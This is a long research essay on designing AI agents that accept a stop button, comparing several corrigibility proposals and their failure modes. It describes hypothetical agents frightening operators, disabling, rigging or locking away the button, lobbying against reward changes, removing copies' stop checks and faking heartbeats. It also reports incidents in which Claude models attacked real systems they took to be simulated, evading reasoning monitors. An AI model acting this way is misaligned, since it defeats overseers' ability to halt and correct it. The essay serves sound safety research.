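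The post lists several flaws. The agent would watch people closely for any sign that they wanted to stop it, since someone might trip on the way to the button. It would want to keep people alive, perhaps in terrible conditions, because dead people cannot show that they want to press the button. It would also have no reason to connect its other machines to the button. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, the agent stops on request while its drones go on to turn everyone into paperclips, and both terms still score high.

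### Provoking people to find out

Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, raised two objections in the comments. The first builds on tailcalled's description of the agent as acting as if the two cases were equally likely and as if the case alone determined what people want. Such an agent would want to know which case it is in. Soares suggested that it could frighten people and see whether they tried to press the button. If they did, it would shut down; otherwise, it would know that nobody was going to stop it and could pursue its task.

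Suppose that staying ready for a shutdown lowers the task payoff from 10 to 9, a scare subtracts 0.2, and a proper shutdown in case s adds the same amount to every option.

- stay ready throughout: 9
- scare people, then decide: 10 − 0.2 = 9.8

The scare helps the agent only if people in case s respond by pressing sooner. If the intervention fixes both whether and when they press, the agent learns nothing from the scare, so it still has to stay ready and scores 9 − 0.2 = 8.8.

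At first tailcalled answered that training would never reward the agent for frightening people, because the simulated people's wishes would not depend on what the agent did. But the post had also suggested switching from one kind of simulated person to the other partway through an episode, and tailcalled and Soares discussed several versions of that schedule. In one, people's wishes could change at a later date, and only the later wishes counted. Soares noted that the agent would resist shutdown in the meantime. Next, tailcalled let case s cover every episode in which someone tries to press the button at any point, and case f only those in which nobody ever does. Soares thought that this agent would still gain by frightening someone, because the person's wish to press the button would then appear sooner.

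In reply, tailcalled argued that frightened people might hide their wish to stop the agent, so an agent trying to learn whether people wanted to stop it would do better to leave the button easy to reach. But tailcalled granted that some kinds of pressure could work, such as pretending that the button was about to become inaccessible.

Soares then described a version that seemed harder to break. In it, something the agent cannot affect determines how strongly people want to stop the agent over time. The agent's utility is B if that desire ever passes a threshold, and V otherwise. But tailcalled objected that if people's wishes keep changing at random, they will almost certainly pass the threshold at some point over a long enough run, so the agent might as well press the button at once.

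### After training, neither case holds

The second objection is that, outside training, people's wish to stop an agent depends on what it does, rather than being fixed on or off. Soares imagined the agent noticing this. Its utility function would not cover the situation, and it might keep people away from the button while it waited for one of the two cases familiar from training to begin.

Tailcalled thought a neural network could learn that people generally react to what it does, except in whether they want to press the button. Soares expected a capable system to find such an exception suspicious and to notice when it no longer held. Training need not reward curiosity about the button specifically. Soares wrote that evolution never favoured inventing condoms, but people invented them using abilities it had favoured for other reasons. Similarly, an agent might learn to investigate oddities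 because that helps it make paperclips, and then investigate its operators.

About a month later, in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), tailcalled accepted much of this for anything more complicated than a stop button. The example is an agent that orders food for a meetup. In training, what people say about food depends only on which food earns the reward. At a real meetup, people object to a dish just after the agent suggests it. After a few such objections, the agent can infer that people are reacting to its suggestions. Their remarks then give it no information about which food earns the reward, so it has no reason to respect them.

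This can happen quickly. Suppose the agent leaves training believing there is only a 0.1% chance that people react to it, and an objection right after a suggestion is nine times as likely if they do. After three such objections the probability is 42%, and after four it is 87%.

For the stop button itself, tailcalled still expected the design to work, because the agent shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to. In the same example, one press would raise the probability to just under 1%, and then the agent would halt. But this assumes that the press is the first reaction the agent sees. An overseer who complains four times before pressing the button gives the agent as much evidence as the guests at the meetup did.

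Training on people who react more realistically would reduce the surprise. But tailcalled rejected this because it would also give the agent some control over those people's wishes during training, restoring the incentive the design was meant to remove.

Soares also thought that others could exploit the agent's false assumption by betting the agent that people would want to stop it as soon as it started to look dangerous. The danger goes beyond losing money, as tailcalled noted. Someone could offer the agent $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable only if nobody then shut it down, and the agent would expect to be paid.

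By the end, Soares agreed that an agent has no reason to hide its aims from people to influence whether they press the button if it assumes that its actions cannot affect whether they want to stop it. They still disagreed about whether training on simulated people with fixed wishes could produce such an agent. Soares also came to see the proposal as similar to an older one, known at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a hidden variable that the agent cannot affect determines whether it should shut down. In the older version, the agent does not treat the button as evidence about that variable. In tailcalled's version it does, so it wants to keep the button, but it must also believe that its actions cannot affect whether the button is pressed, which Soares considered a more brittle falsehood.

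### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell give each of the two assumptions to a separate planner inside one agent. The agent acts once before people decide whether to press the button and once after.

1. The task subagent maximises E[R_N | do(H=1), observations].
2. The shutdown subagent maximises E[R_S | do(H=0), observations].
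3. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it. Otherwise it takes a default action chosen in advance.

The subagents can bargain and make binding contracts. Each is certain whether someone will press the button, so each is willing to bet all its influence over the second action on its prediction. If someone presses the button, the shutdown subagent takes control, and if nobody does, the task subagent takes control. For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell use one subagent for each possible time of the first press and one for the case where nobody presses it.

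In the running example, let the default be to do nothing:

| Action | Task subagent | Shutdown subagent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Default |
| Work | 10 | 0 | Allowed |
| Disable the button and halting machinery | 9 | −k | Vetoed |
| Build a helper with no stop function | 10.5 | −k | Vetoed |

Causal indifference adds the same two expectations, so a gain on the task can offset a small loss on shutdown, which a veto does not allow. Suppose ordinary work carries a 1% risk that the halting machinery will fail, and k is 100. Causal indifference scores working at 9, a task gain of 10 minus a shutdown loss of 1, so the agent works. The shutdown subagent compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the work, so the agent does nothing. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that the shutdown subagent must be able to do better than the default, or it will veto everything. They leave open how to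 choose the default and how to divide bargaining power between the subagents.

The veto protects the agent's ability to halt, but not the button itself. When a commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would let the agent remove the button, the reply was yes, because that subagent expects the button to be pressed anyway. Another commenter pointed out that both subagents care a great deal about reading the button accurately but not about whether people can reach it, so they might agree to lock it in a vault surrounded by sensors. The post concedes that the agent makes no effort to keep the button working or its operators alive.

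The commenter who asked about removing the button also recalled a problem with agents that are certain no press will come. Suppose that faulty parts still bring the average value of working down to 6.8, but the overseer's presses have nothing to do with the parts. The agent can give up 1 point to rig the button so that it presses itself if the parts are faulty. An agent that treats "no press" as an observation concludes that, if it rigs the button, the parts must be sound. It scores rigging at 10 − 1 = 9 and not rigging at 6.8, so it rigs the button. Under do(H=1), rigging gives the agent no evidence about the parts and scores 6.8 − 1 = 5.8. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents use interventions, so they avoid this mistake.

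An agent that plans on a deliberately false model does not avoid bad bets, as Jessica Taylor observed in the comments. For example, an outsider could pay the agent 0.1 for a promise to hand over 10 if anyone presses the button. The task subagent is sure it will never have to pay, and the shutdown subagent does not object if R_S ignores money. If the probability of a press is 0.4, the operators lose 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9 on average. The first remedy proposed in reply was to add a subagent that would use the true model to trade inside the agent. Nobody in the discussion could show whether this would bring back a reason to influence the button.

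### Conflict inside the planning model

A planning model that is false about the button but accurate about the people who use it can cause a further problem. In the interlock agent's planning world, someone presses the button with probability 0.4 and the agent carries on. Suppose the model correctly predicts that people will then cut the power, which brings the reward to 0. A press now reduces this agent's reward as much as it reduces an ordinary reward maximiser's, so the friendly chat that makes a press less likely again scores 8, against 6 for working.

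The agent chats to prevent a conflict that would happen only in its model. In the real world the button works, so nobody needs to cut the power. Fixing the button at "not pressed" may not help, because modelled people who find the button stuck could also cut the power. Fixing people's wishes, as tailcalled proposed, avoids this conflict because nobody in case f wants to stop the agent.

Holtman simulated a similar conflict in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. An agent runs a car factory and earns twice as much for a petrol car as for an electric one. After six steps, people use an input terminal to send it a new reward function that penalises petrol cars. The agent can postpone this by lobbying them, but it then builds a tenth fewer cars in that step. In a simple version of this world, an agent with the safety design never lobbied, while an ordinary agent lobbied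 whenever doing so could cause any delay.

Holtman then gave the people another way to respond. To value a change of reward function, the agent simulates a future in which it ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars. The people in that future try the terminal again, conclude that something has broken, and attack the factory to destroy the equipment for making petrol cars. Postponing the real update also postpones this imaginary attack, so the real agent lobbied when each step of lobbying delayed the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps. It did not lobby when it had less power than that, or when each step delayed the update by a full step or more. Holtman found it encouraging that the safety design worked better for a more powerful agent.

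The real people in the simulation never attacked anything, because their terminal worked. The result also explains Holtman's warning against making the people in such an agent's model stronger. If the modelled people can do more damage in the simulated future, the agent has more reason to keep the real people away from the terminal.

### What a useful falsehood costs

Even when the false assumption works as intended, it distorts every decision that depends on the chance of being stopped. Suppose the agent can save its progress partway through a job. Saving lowers its score by 1 point but preserves work worth 8 points if someone stops the agent, which happens with probability 0.4.

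- value of saving in truth: 0.4 × 8 − 1 = 2.2
- value of saving under do(H=1): 0 × 8 − 1 = −1

The agent does not save its progress. The interlock agent does not either, because nothing interrupts its work in the planning world. An agent that planned with the true figure of 0.4 would save its progress, but it would also disable the button.

A designer can recover some of the loss by counting saved work in the shutdown reward. If the objective gives equal weight to stopping and not stopping, the agent behaves as if the chance of a stop were one half, and it puts the net value of saving at 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3. It would then give up as many as 4 points to save, when saving is worth only 3.2. Weights of 0.6 for no stop and 0.4 for a stop would give the right answer, but the designer would have to know them in advance. If the agent could update the weights from its own forecast of presses, it would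 again have a reason to influence the forecast.

A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* worried that the shutdown subagent would block long-term investments. In the example, doing nothing yields 0 at every step, while investing loses 1 at first and then yields 10 at every later step. A subagent that is sure of an early shutdown expects only the loss. The reply was that the shutdown subagent has its own utility function, which need not count task rewards. If R_S ignores task rewards, the subagent no longer blocks the investment, but R_S also ignores saved work, so the subagent has no reason to bargain for saving it.

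Holtman's car factory simulations show similar losses. In one, the equipment for electric cars breaks down permanently at step 10 unless the agent pauses for maintenance at step 3. The agent is rewarded for petrol cars at that point and plans as if that will never change, so it skips the maintenance. After the switch, it builds electric cars for three steps and then stands idle. In another run, the agent stops production just before the switch to install extra petrol equipment that it never uses.

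Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to civil servants who keep awarding grants under an old policy until the new one takes effect. They may know the change is coming, but acting on that knowledge is not their job. The blindness is useful because it keeps the agent from lobbying against the change. To restore the maintenance, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for losing the ability to make electric cars, and the agent then did the work at step 3. A longer list of penalties could preserve other abilities, but the designer has to think of each one.

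### Models told they were in a simulation

Some deployed language models have been given a false premise and then encountered evidence against it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents show how the models behaved as evidence against the premise built up, although there was no stop signal and nobody had made the premise false on purpose.

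The models had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, and each involved a different model.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it anyway. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. In the original run, the model later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

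Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had earlier reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then dismissed the concern, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

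The July report attributed most of the behaviour to a false belief. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models also read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with stronger signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single outputs from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to judge them real.

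It is hard to tell from a model's stated reasoning whether it relies on a premise or uses it as an excuse. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A designer who instructed a model to assume that nobody would stop it would face the same difficulty.

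In a later replication of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the replication.

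## When the agent's concepts change after the stop signal is defined

An agent can discover that its planning model is false and still know what the stop variable refers to. But if learning also changes the concepts the agent uses to describe the world, the variable may then refer to nothing, or to several things.

An ontology shift is a change in the basic objects and states an agent uses to describe the world. Correcting the errors in earlier sections does not require one. If the agent learns that the overseer presses the button on 50% of jobs instead of 40%, one number in the rule for H changes. If it discovers a cable under its delivery route, its model gains an arrow. In both cases the model still contains H, and do(H=0) sets the same variable as before.

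Suppose instead that the agent replaces "pressed" and "not pressed" with the voltage in the button's cable at every millisecond. The new model has no H, and several definitions could replace it, such as a high voltage for one millisecond or for a tenth of a second. A short burst of electrical interference would count as a press under the first definition but not under the second. If the new model tracked only the building's total power use, nothing in it would correspond to a press.

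An intervention needs a variable to act on. If the planning software continues without one, the agent again compares a value of 6 for working with 9 for disabling the button. The agent that mistook a lamp for the stop signal chose the wrong variable from a fixed list, whereas here the list changes.

### De Blanc's translation between models

The same problem arises for any goal that refers to states of a model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, and whose model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include atoms. The agent has to translate its goal before it can plan.

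De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the transition probabilities between states. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's possible actions and sensor readings stay the same when it changes models.

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

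1. Write the old model and the new one as matrices, T₀ and A₀ for the old model and T₁ and A₁ for the new one.
2. Choose a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map that goes the other way. De Blanc writes the second map φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.
3. Check the maps against the effects of actions. Translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model, so φ⁻¹T₀^xφ should be close to T₁^x. Likewise, φT₁^xφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀^x.
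4. Check them against the sensor readings. A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.
5. Add up the mismatches, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Adjust the maps in small steps until the total stops falling.
6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to.

The best result from ten runs, each with random starting values, was:

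| New place | Corresponding old place | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition about the original goal.

The method is meant to preserve how states respond to actions and what the agent senses in them, but not the states' names or the designer's reasons for valuing them. Losing those reasons can matter even in the corridor. Suppose the original goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. The same map gives a utility of 0.496 to the middle place in the new model and 1 to the fourth, so the agent stands next to the right end. If the designer had chosen the third place because it was two steps from a charging point at the left end, the agent is now in the wrong place. In the old model, "two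 steps from the left end" and "next to the right end" described the same place, and the utility function did not record which one the designer meant.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models. The search also found several locally best maps, so the result can depend on where the search starts. The method would need an extension to handle models with continuous states or agents whose sensors are replaced.

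### One agent becomes three copies

Suppose an agent's first model represents the agent as either "running" or "stopped". The penalty k applies if the agent is "running" after a stop request. In fact, three copies of the agent's program run on separate servers to guard against hardware faults. Each copy checks for the stop signal, and all three have halted together after each of a thousand presses of the stop button.

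The agent then learns a better model, with a separate variable for each copy. This model allows eight combinations of running and halted copies, but in the record the copies are either all running or all halted. "Stopped" could now mean that this copy has halted, that most copies have halted, or that all of them have. All three meanings give the same answer for every case in the record.

Now suppose that checking for the signal takes time. Removing the check from one copy raises the task payoff by 0.2, but that copy then ignores presses. With k at 100, a causally indifferent agent scores its options as follows:

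| Checks removed | "This copy halts" | "Most copies halt" | "All copies halt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One other copy's | 10.2 | 10.2 | −89.8 |
| Both other copies' | 10.4 | −89.6 | −89.6 |
| All three | −89.4 | −89.4 | −89.4 |

The agent removes both other copies' checks under the first reading, so two copies keep running after a press. It removes one check under the second reading and none under the third. If all three copies plan with the first reading, and none foresees that the others will do the same, each removes the other two copies' checks and a press halts none of them.

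The safety interlock agent gets no reward for shutdown, so the ambiguity cannot affect its score. But in the world it uses for planning, pressing the button stops nothing, so it scores 10.6 for removing all three checks.

Pressing the button again would not settle which reading is right, because the copies would again halt together. In the lamp example, the designer could add training examples in which the lamp and the button disagreed, but the two-state model here cannot describe a case in which one copy is running and two have halted. A designer who foresaw the problem could specify "all copies", but a later model might also replace the concept of a copy, perhaps with that of program pieces that servers exchange as needed.

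De Blanc's method would choose between the interpretations according to the agent's sensors. If the agent's only sensor shows whether any work is being done, a state with one running copy gives the same sensor output as the old "running" state, so the method would favour "all copies halt". A status light on the agent's own server would favour "this copy halts", and a display of the copies' majority vote would favour "most copies halt". The designer may have picked the sensor for unrelated reasons.

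### When a translation is guaranteed

Two models can make identical predictions with different internal variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a hidden variable in one model must be recoverable from the hidden variables in another. They assume that the models agree about two observations and that each model's hidden variables explain everything the observations have in common. They prove that recovery is then guaranteed if and only if the first model's variable can also be worked out from either observation alone. A variable that explains everything the observations have in common and can be worked out from either one is called a natural latent.

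One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. An agent can estimate it from any large chunk of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no information about the others. A goal about temperature may therefore survive a change in the agent's model of physics better than de Blanc's example suggests.

The old "stopped" state could also qualify as a natural latent. Suppose the observations are the logs of two of the servers. As long as the copies halt together, either log is enough to determine whether the agent has stopped. If nothing else links the logs, any other model that explains them is guaranteed to contain the same distinction. Once the copies can halt separately, one server's log is not enough to determine what the other copies are doing, so none of the three readings of "stopped" is a natural latent and the guarantee no longer applies.

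The theorem also allows for small errors, measured as remaining uncertainty. If two copies disagree 1% of the time, seeing one log leaves at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other copy, which is a small error for a translation. But the plans in the table differ only because of cases where the copies disagree, and the agent can make those cases common by removing checks.

### Defining the signal by sensor readings

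De Blanc considers avoiding translation by defining goals in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel.

This works fairly well for the incoming stop signal. If H stands for a bit that reaches the agent's computer, new concepts need not change what counts as a stop request. The drawback, described earlier, is that the agent may knowingly cut the cable that carries the signal.

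Halting is harder to define by sensors because it happens on several servers. Suppose each server sends a monitor a regular pulse, called a heartbeat, while its copy is running. The shutdown reward is 0 if the monitor receives no heartbeats after a press, and −k otherwise. This definition doesn't rely on the agent's concept of a copy, and it requires all three copies to halt. But the agent could remove all three checks and arrange for the heartbeats to stop after a press. If arranging this lowers its score by 0.1, it gets 10.6 − 0.1 = 10.5, compared with 10 for leaving everything alone. De Blanc rejects goals based on sensor readings because the signal is only a proxy for what people want to happen, and the agent may manipulate it.

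Holtman proposes penalizing such tampering so that the agent expects to lose more than it gains. The designer caps any plan's total reward at B, then sets a penalty of 200B for setting off the sensors in the protected zones described earlier. A plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection loses 0.01 × 200B = 2B on average, more than it can gain. But a very high penalty may lead the agent to put resources into defending the protected zone and endanger bystanders.

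Holtman therefore adds a decoy button in a zone with a lower penalty. Pressing it earns the agent more than B, so an agent that finds an easy way past the sensors should go there first. The press then triggers an interlock that stops the agent. None of these measures would catch an agent that moved a copy to a fourth server with no heartbeat line, because it would not enter a protected zone.

### Matching a description to the learned model

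*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) bases the agent's utility on the state of the world in its learned model, instead of on its sensor readings. The designer cannot know what variables the model will contain, so the utility function starts as a set of specifications, such as text descriptions or images. A matching algorithm then searches the learned model for structures that fit them.

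In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, and the agent observes two of them. It earns 1 whenever its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed". The observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent infers a third variable and takes the quoted phrase to refer to it.

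The agent can also overwrite its own observations. Hibbard proves that it will not. Its score depends on the hidden variable, and its guesses would be worse if it could not observe the other two variables. The environment has a 1% chance of departing from its cycle at each step, so the agent has to keep watching. In a fully predictable environment, it would have no reason to keep watching once it had learned the pattern.

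This approach removes the incentive to fake the heartbeats. An agent scored on whether the copies in its model have halted gains nothing by silencing the monitor, because it still believes the copies are running. With all three checks removed and the heartbeats silenced, it scores 10.5 − 100 = −89.5.

Matching a specification to a variable in the agent's learned model does not settle what "stopped" means. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may fit no variable, or more than one, and that the match may change as learning continues. Suppose that on Monday the algorithm matches "stopped" to a variable that covers only this copy of the agent, and the agent removes the other copies' checks. On Friday, with more data, the algorithm matches "stopped" to a variable that covers all copies. The agent would no longer choose to remove the checks, but it has already removed them.

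If nothing matches the specification, Hibbard's agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. For a stop signal, the designer would have to decide what the agent may do while it has no match. Hibbard expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough about that world to write workable specifications, but argues from simple examples in which the agent's actions affect only what it observes.

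### Holtman's grounding condition

Holtman's condition for reasonable learning requires the model to predict roughly the right sensor readings for every state and action, but leaves the model's internal description free to change. To apply the condition, the designer defines two functions. The function *sr* gives the sensor readings that a real-world state produces, and *srp* extracts the corresponding readings from a state of the planning model. The two sets of readings must approximately match both at the start and one step later.

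The reward function then uses only the readings that *srp* extracts, and the rest of the model can be almost a black box. The agent could replace its model of one program with a model of three copies without disrupting the reward, as long as the new model has a suitable *srp*.

But a grounded model still does not determine how to combine the heartbeats, so someone has to decide whether one, two or three must stop. A model can also meet the condition while leaving out a copy that sits idle on a server with no sensor, because the readings now and one step later are the same with or without that copy. Because the reward depends on readings, the agent can again gain by faking them.

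A designer could combine the approaches by using the heartbeats to identify the variables that represent the copies, then scoring the agent on those variables. Once the variables were identified, faking the heartbeats would no longer help the agent. The designer would still have to choose among the three readings and find a way to detect copies that have no sensor.

### Fixed intervention points in neural networks

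In a neural network, a fixed intervention point might be a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Moving the activations along this direction can strengthen or weaken a concept, and a simple classifier called a probe can use the direction to detect the concept. Recent experiments test whether a direction still represents the same concept after further training, but they study concepts such as truth and refusal, not stop signals.

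Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related concepts on two models, then tested the same probes again after updating the models. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with probes on a three-billion-parameter model losing 8 to 10 points out of 100 after fine-tuning.

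How often a probe loses accuracy after a model update depends heavily on the concept it detects. Across all updates, 57% of Duan's tests of privacy probes showed a large drop in accuracy, compared with 8% for refusal-related probes. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still represented the concept, but in a different direction.

Other studies found much less movement. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe's direction barely changed across three stages of post-training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between the base model and the post-trained models was lower, at 0.72 or 0.83 depending on model size. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similarity of about 0.97 between truth probes trained before and after a model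 was fine-tuned to adopt various personas.

Finer features can change even when activations stay similar, though. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small model and found that its activations kept a similarity of at least 0.96 to the originals. After one of the tasks, however, the features that a fixed dictionary extracted from a late layer had a similarity of only 0.56. The drop may be partly due to the old dictionary fitting the new model poorly, but a designer who had used an entry in that dictionary to define the stop signal would face the same problem either way.

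A direction's meaning can also change without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that separated true answers from false ones in a 27-billion-parameter model. After a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, true and false answers about its consciousness had swapped sides, while answers about basic science mostly stayed where they were. In a separate experiment, pushing activations along a direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Rechecking an intervention point after each round of training would miss changes that happen during a conversation. If representations of stop requests change similarly, a fixed direction would be least reliable in a long conversation about shutdown.

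A designer could build the intervention into the network's weights, but Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that such an edit can survive fine-tuning while its effect disappears. One edit cut the average length of a model's answers from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, but ordinary fine-tuning brought it back up to 128.2. Yet across all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit itself, so the models must have recovered their old behaviour in other ways. Edits usually lost more of their effect when the new training data worked against them. A designer would therefore have to test the model's behaviour rather than only check that the edit is still in the weights.

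Finding a concept again after it has moved may not be enough to control it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for changing them. The best direction for detection differed from the best direction for control in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A designer might use a new probe to confirm that a network still represents a stop request, but would have to find where to intervene separately.

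## Agents with no explicit causal graph

A probe can show that a network represents a stop request, but that is not enough to apply do(H=0). The intervention requires H, the other variables and their rules to be separate parts, like the named nodes in Holtman's diagrams.

A language-model agent has no causal diagram that a designer could redraw. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. At each turn the model reads a text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Some of the agent's information about a stop button is in the context, such as in its instructions or a tool's output. The rest is in the network's weights, which also encode everything else it has learned. According to *An Introduction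 to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. But an implicit model has no labelled node for H and no arrows that a designer could cut.

If an agent has no explicit causal graph to edit, its designers can instead tell it to assume that nobody will stop it, edit the activations that seem to represent the stop signal, have it plan with a separate model that contains H, or train it so that stops don't count against it.

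### Telling the agent to assume no stop

A language model predicts each token given everything in its context, so the sentence "nobody will press the button today" works like an observation that H=1 rather than the intervention do(H=1). In the variant where the overseer presses only for faulty parts, a model can infer from the sentence that the parts are sound and therefore expect 10 from working instead of 6.8.

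The sentence is also evidence about the people who wrote it, so it can change an assumption besides the one the designer meant to change. Suppose developers put it in 90% of their test prompts and 10% of their prompts for real work, and both kinds of prompt are equally common. A model that has learned these frequencies would raise its probability of being in a test from 0.5 to 0.9 on reading the sentence.

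The agent's own words also go into its context, where it can mistake a guess for a fact. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. Acting alone, the model doesn't know where the prize is and opens a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize. The correct probability is one half, because the model's choice was an intervention and carries no information about what the boxes hold.

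A work log could mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose technicians write "parts checked, all sound" only after an inspection, and the sentence appears in the logs of the 60% of jobs that had sound parts. A model that imitates these logs writes the sentence 60% of the time without inspecting anything. If it then treats the sentence as a technician's report, it expects sound parts, no press and a score of 10. If it treats the sentence as its own action, the probability of sound parts stays at 0.6 and the expected score from working is 6.8, so replacing any faulty parts first is better, with a score of 9.

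Ortega and colleagues also had a model imitate an expert who was choosing among five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model reads its own choices as the expert's, each choice of a machine multiplies the odds that it is better than any given rival by six. A failure to pay divides those odds by only three, so they double whenever the model tries a machine and wins nothing. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the model settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

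The proposed remedy is to train the model while it acts. After each step, an expert who can see the hidden facts reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the model for having given that action a low probability. Developers now train language models extensively on the results of their own actions, which should make such mistakes rarer than in 2021. But this training covers only the effect of setting the model's actions, given what it observes, so it does not cover the effect of setting a stop signal, which is an observation to the agent.

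For practical purposes, Ortega and colleagues advise treating x and do(x) as entirely different symbols, which a model must learn separately. Three yes-or-no events have 2³ = 8 possible histories if the model only observes them, and 4³ = 64 if someone may have set any of them. A designer could in principle train a model to read a marked phrase as do(H=1), but the training data would have to include jobs on which someone actually held the button up, whatever the state of the parts. Kim (2026) likewise concludes in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that recordings are not enough without interventions or further assumptions.

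### Forecasting the effect of a described change

In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use a written description of an intervention. They ran the strategy game Freeciv with up to ten computer-controlled civilisations and saved 1,900 decision points from 475 game worlds. At eligible points they changed one thing, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and ran the game forward both with and without the change. Each of eleven models read the game's history and a description of the change, then forecast quantities such as military strength for both versions. The researchers matched every kind of change with a placebo that had little or no effect.

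Let d be the true effect of an edit and d̂ the effect a model predicts. The score is

1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|,

so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one that always predicts no effect gets 0. With a full view of the game, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3. Their errors added up to more than 1.3 times the true effects, and they would have done better to predict that nothing would change. Chance events in the game limited the best achievable score to about 0.39. A tool-assisted system with a manual of the game's rules reached 0.13.

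Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they shifted their forecasts as much after a placebo as after a real edit. A designer who writes that the button is fixed at "not pressed" wants the model to change only its predictions about being halted, and a model that overreacts to placebos may well change its other predictions too. The size of the error also matters. Under do(H=1), the agent's choice would reverse if it falsely predicted a gain of more than 1 point from disabling the button. Structured reasoning improved the forecasts of the strongest model that Li and colleagues studied in more detail, so some of the error may come from how models reason rather than from what they know.

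### What capable agents must have learned

A more capable agent could have an accurate causal model even though current models forecast poorly. Two theorems mentioned earlier in the discussion of accuracy show that, under certain conditions, such an agent must have learned one.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove the first theorem by showing how an outsider can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The outsider tells the agent about mixtures of interventions in varying proportions and looks for the mixture at which the agent's choice changes.

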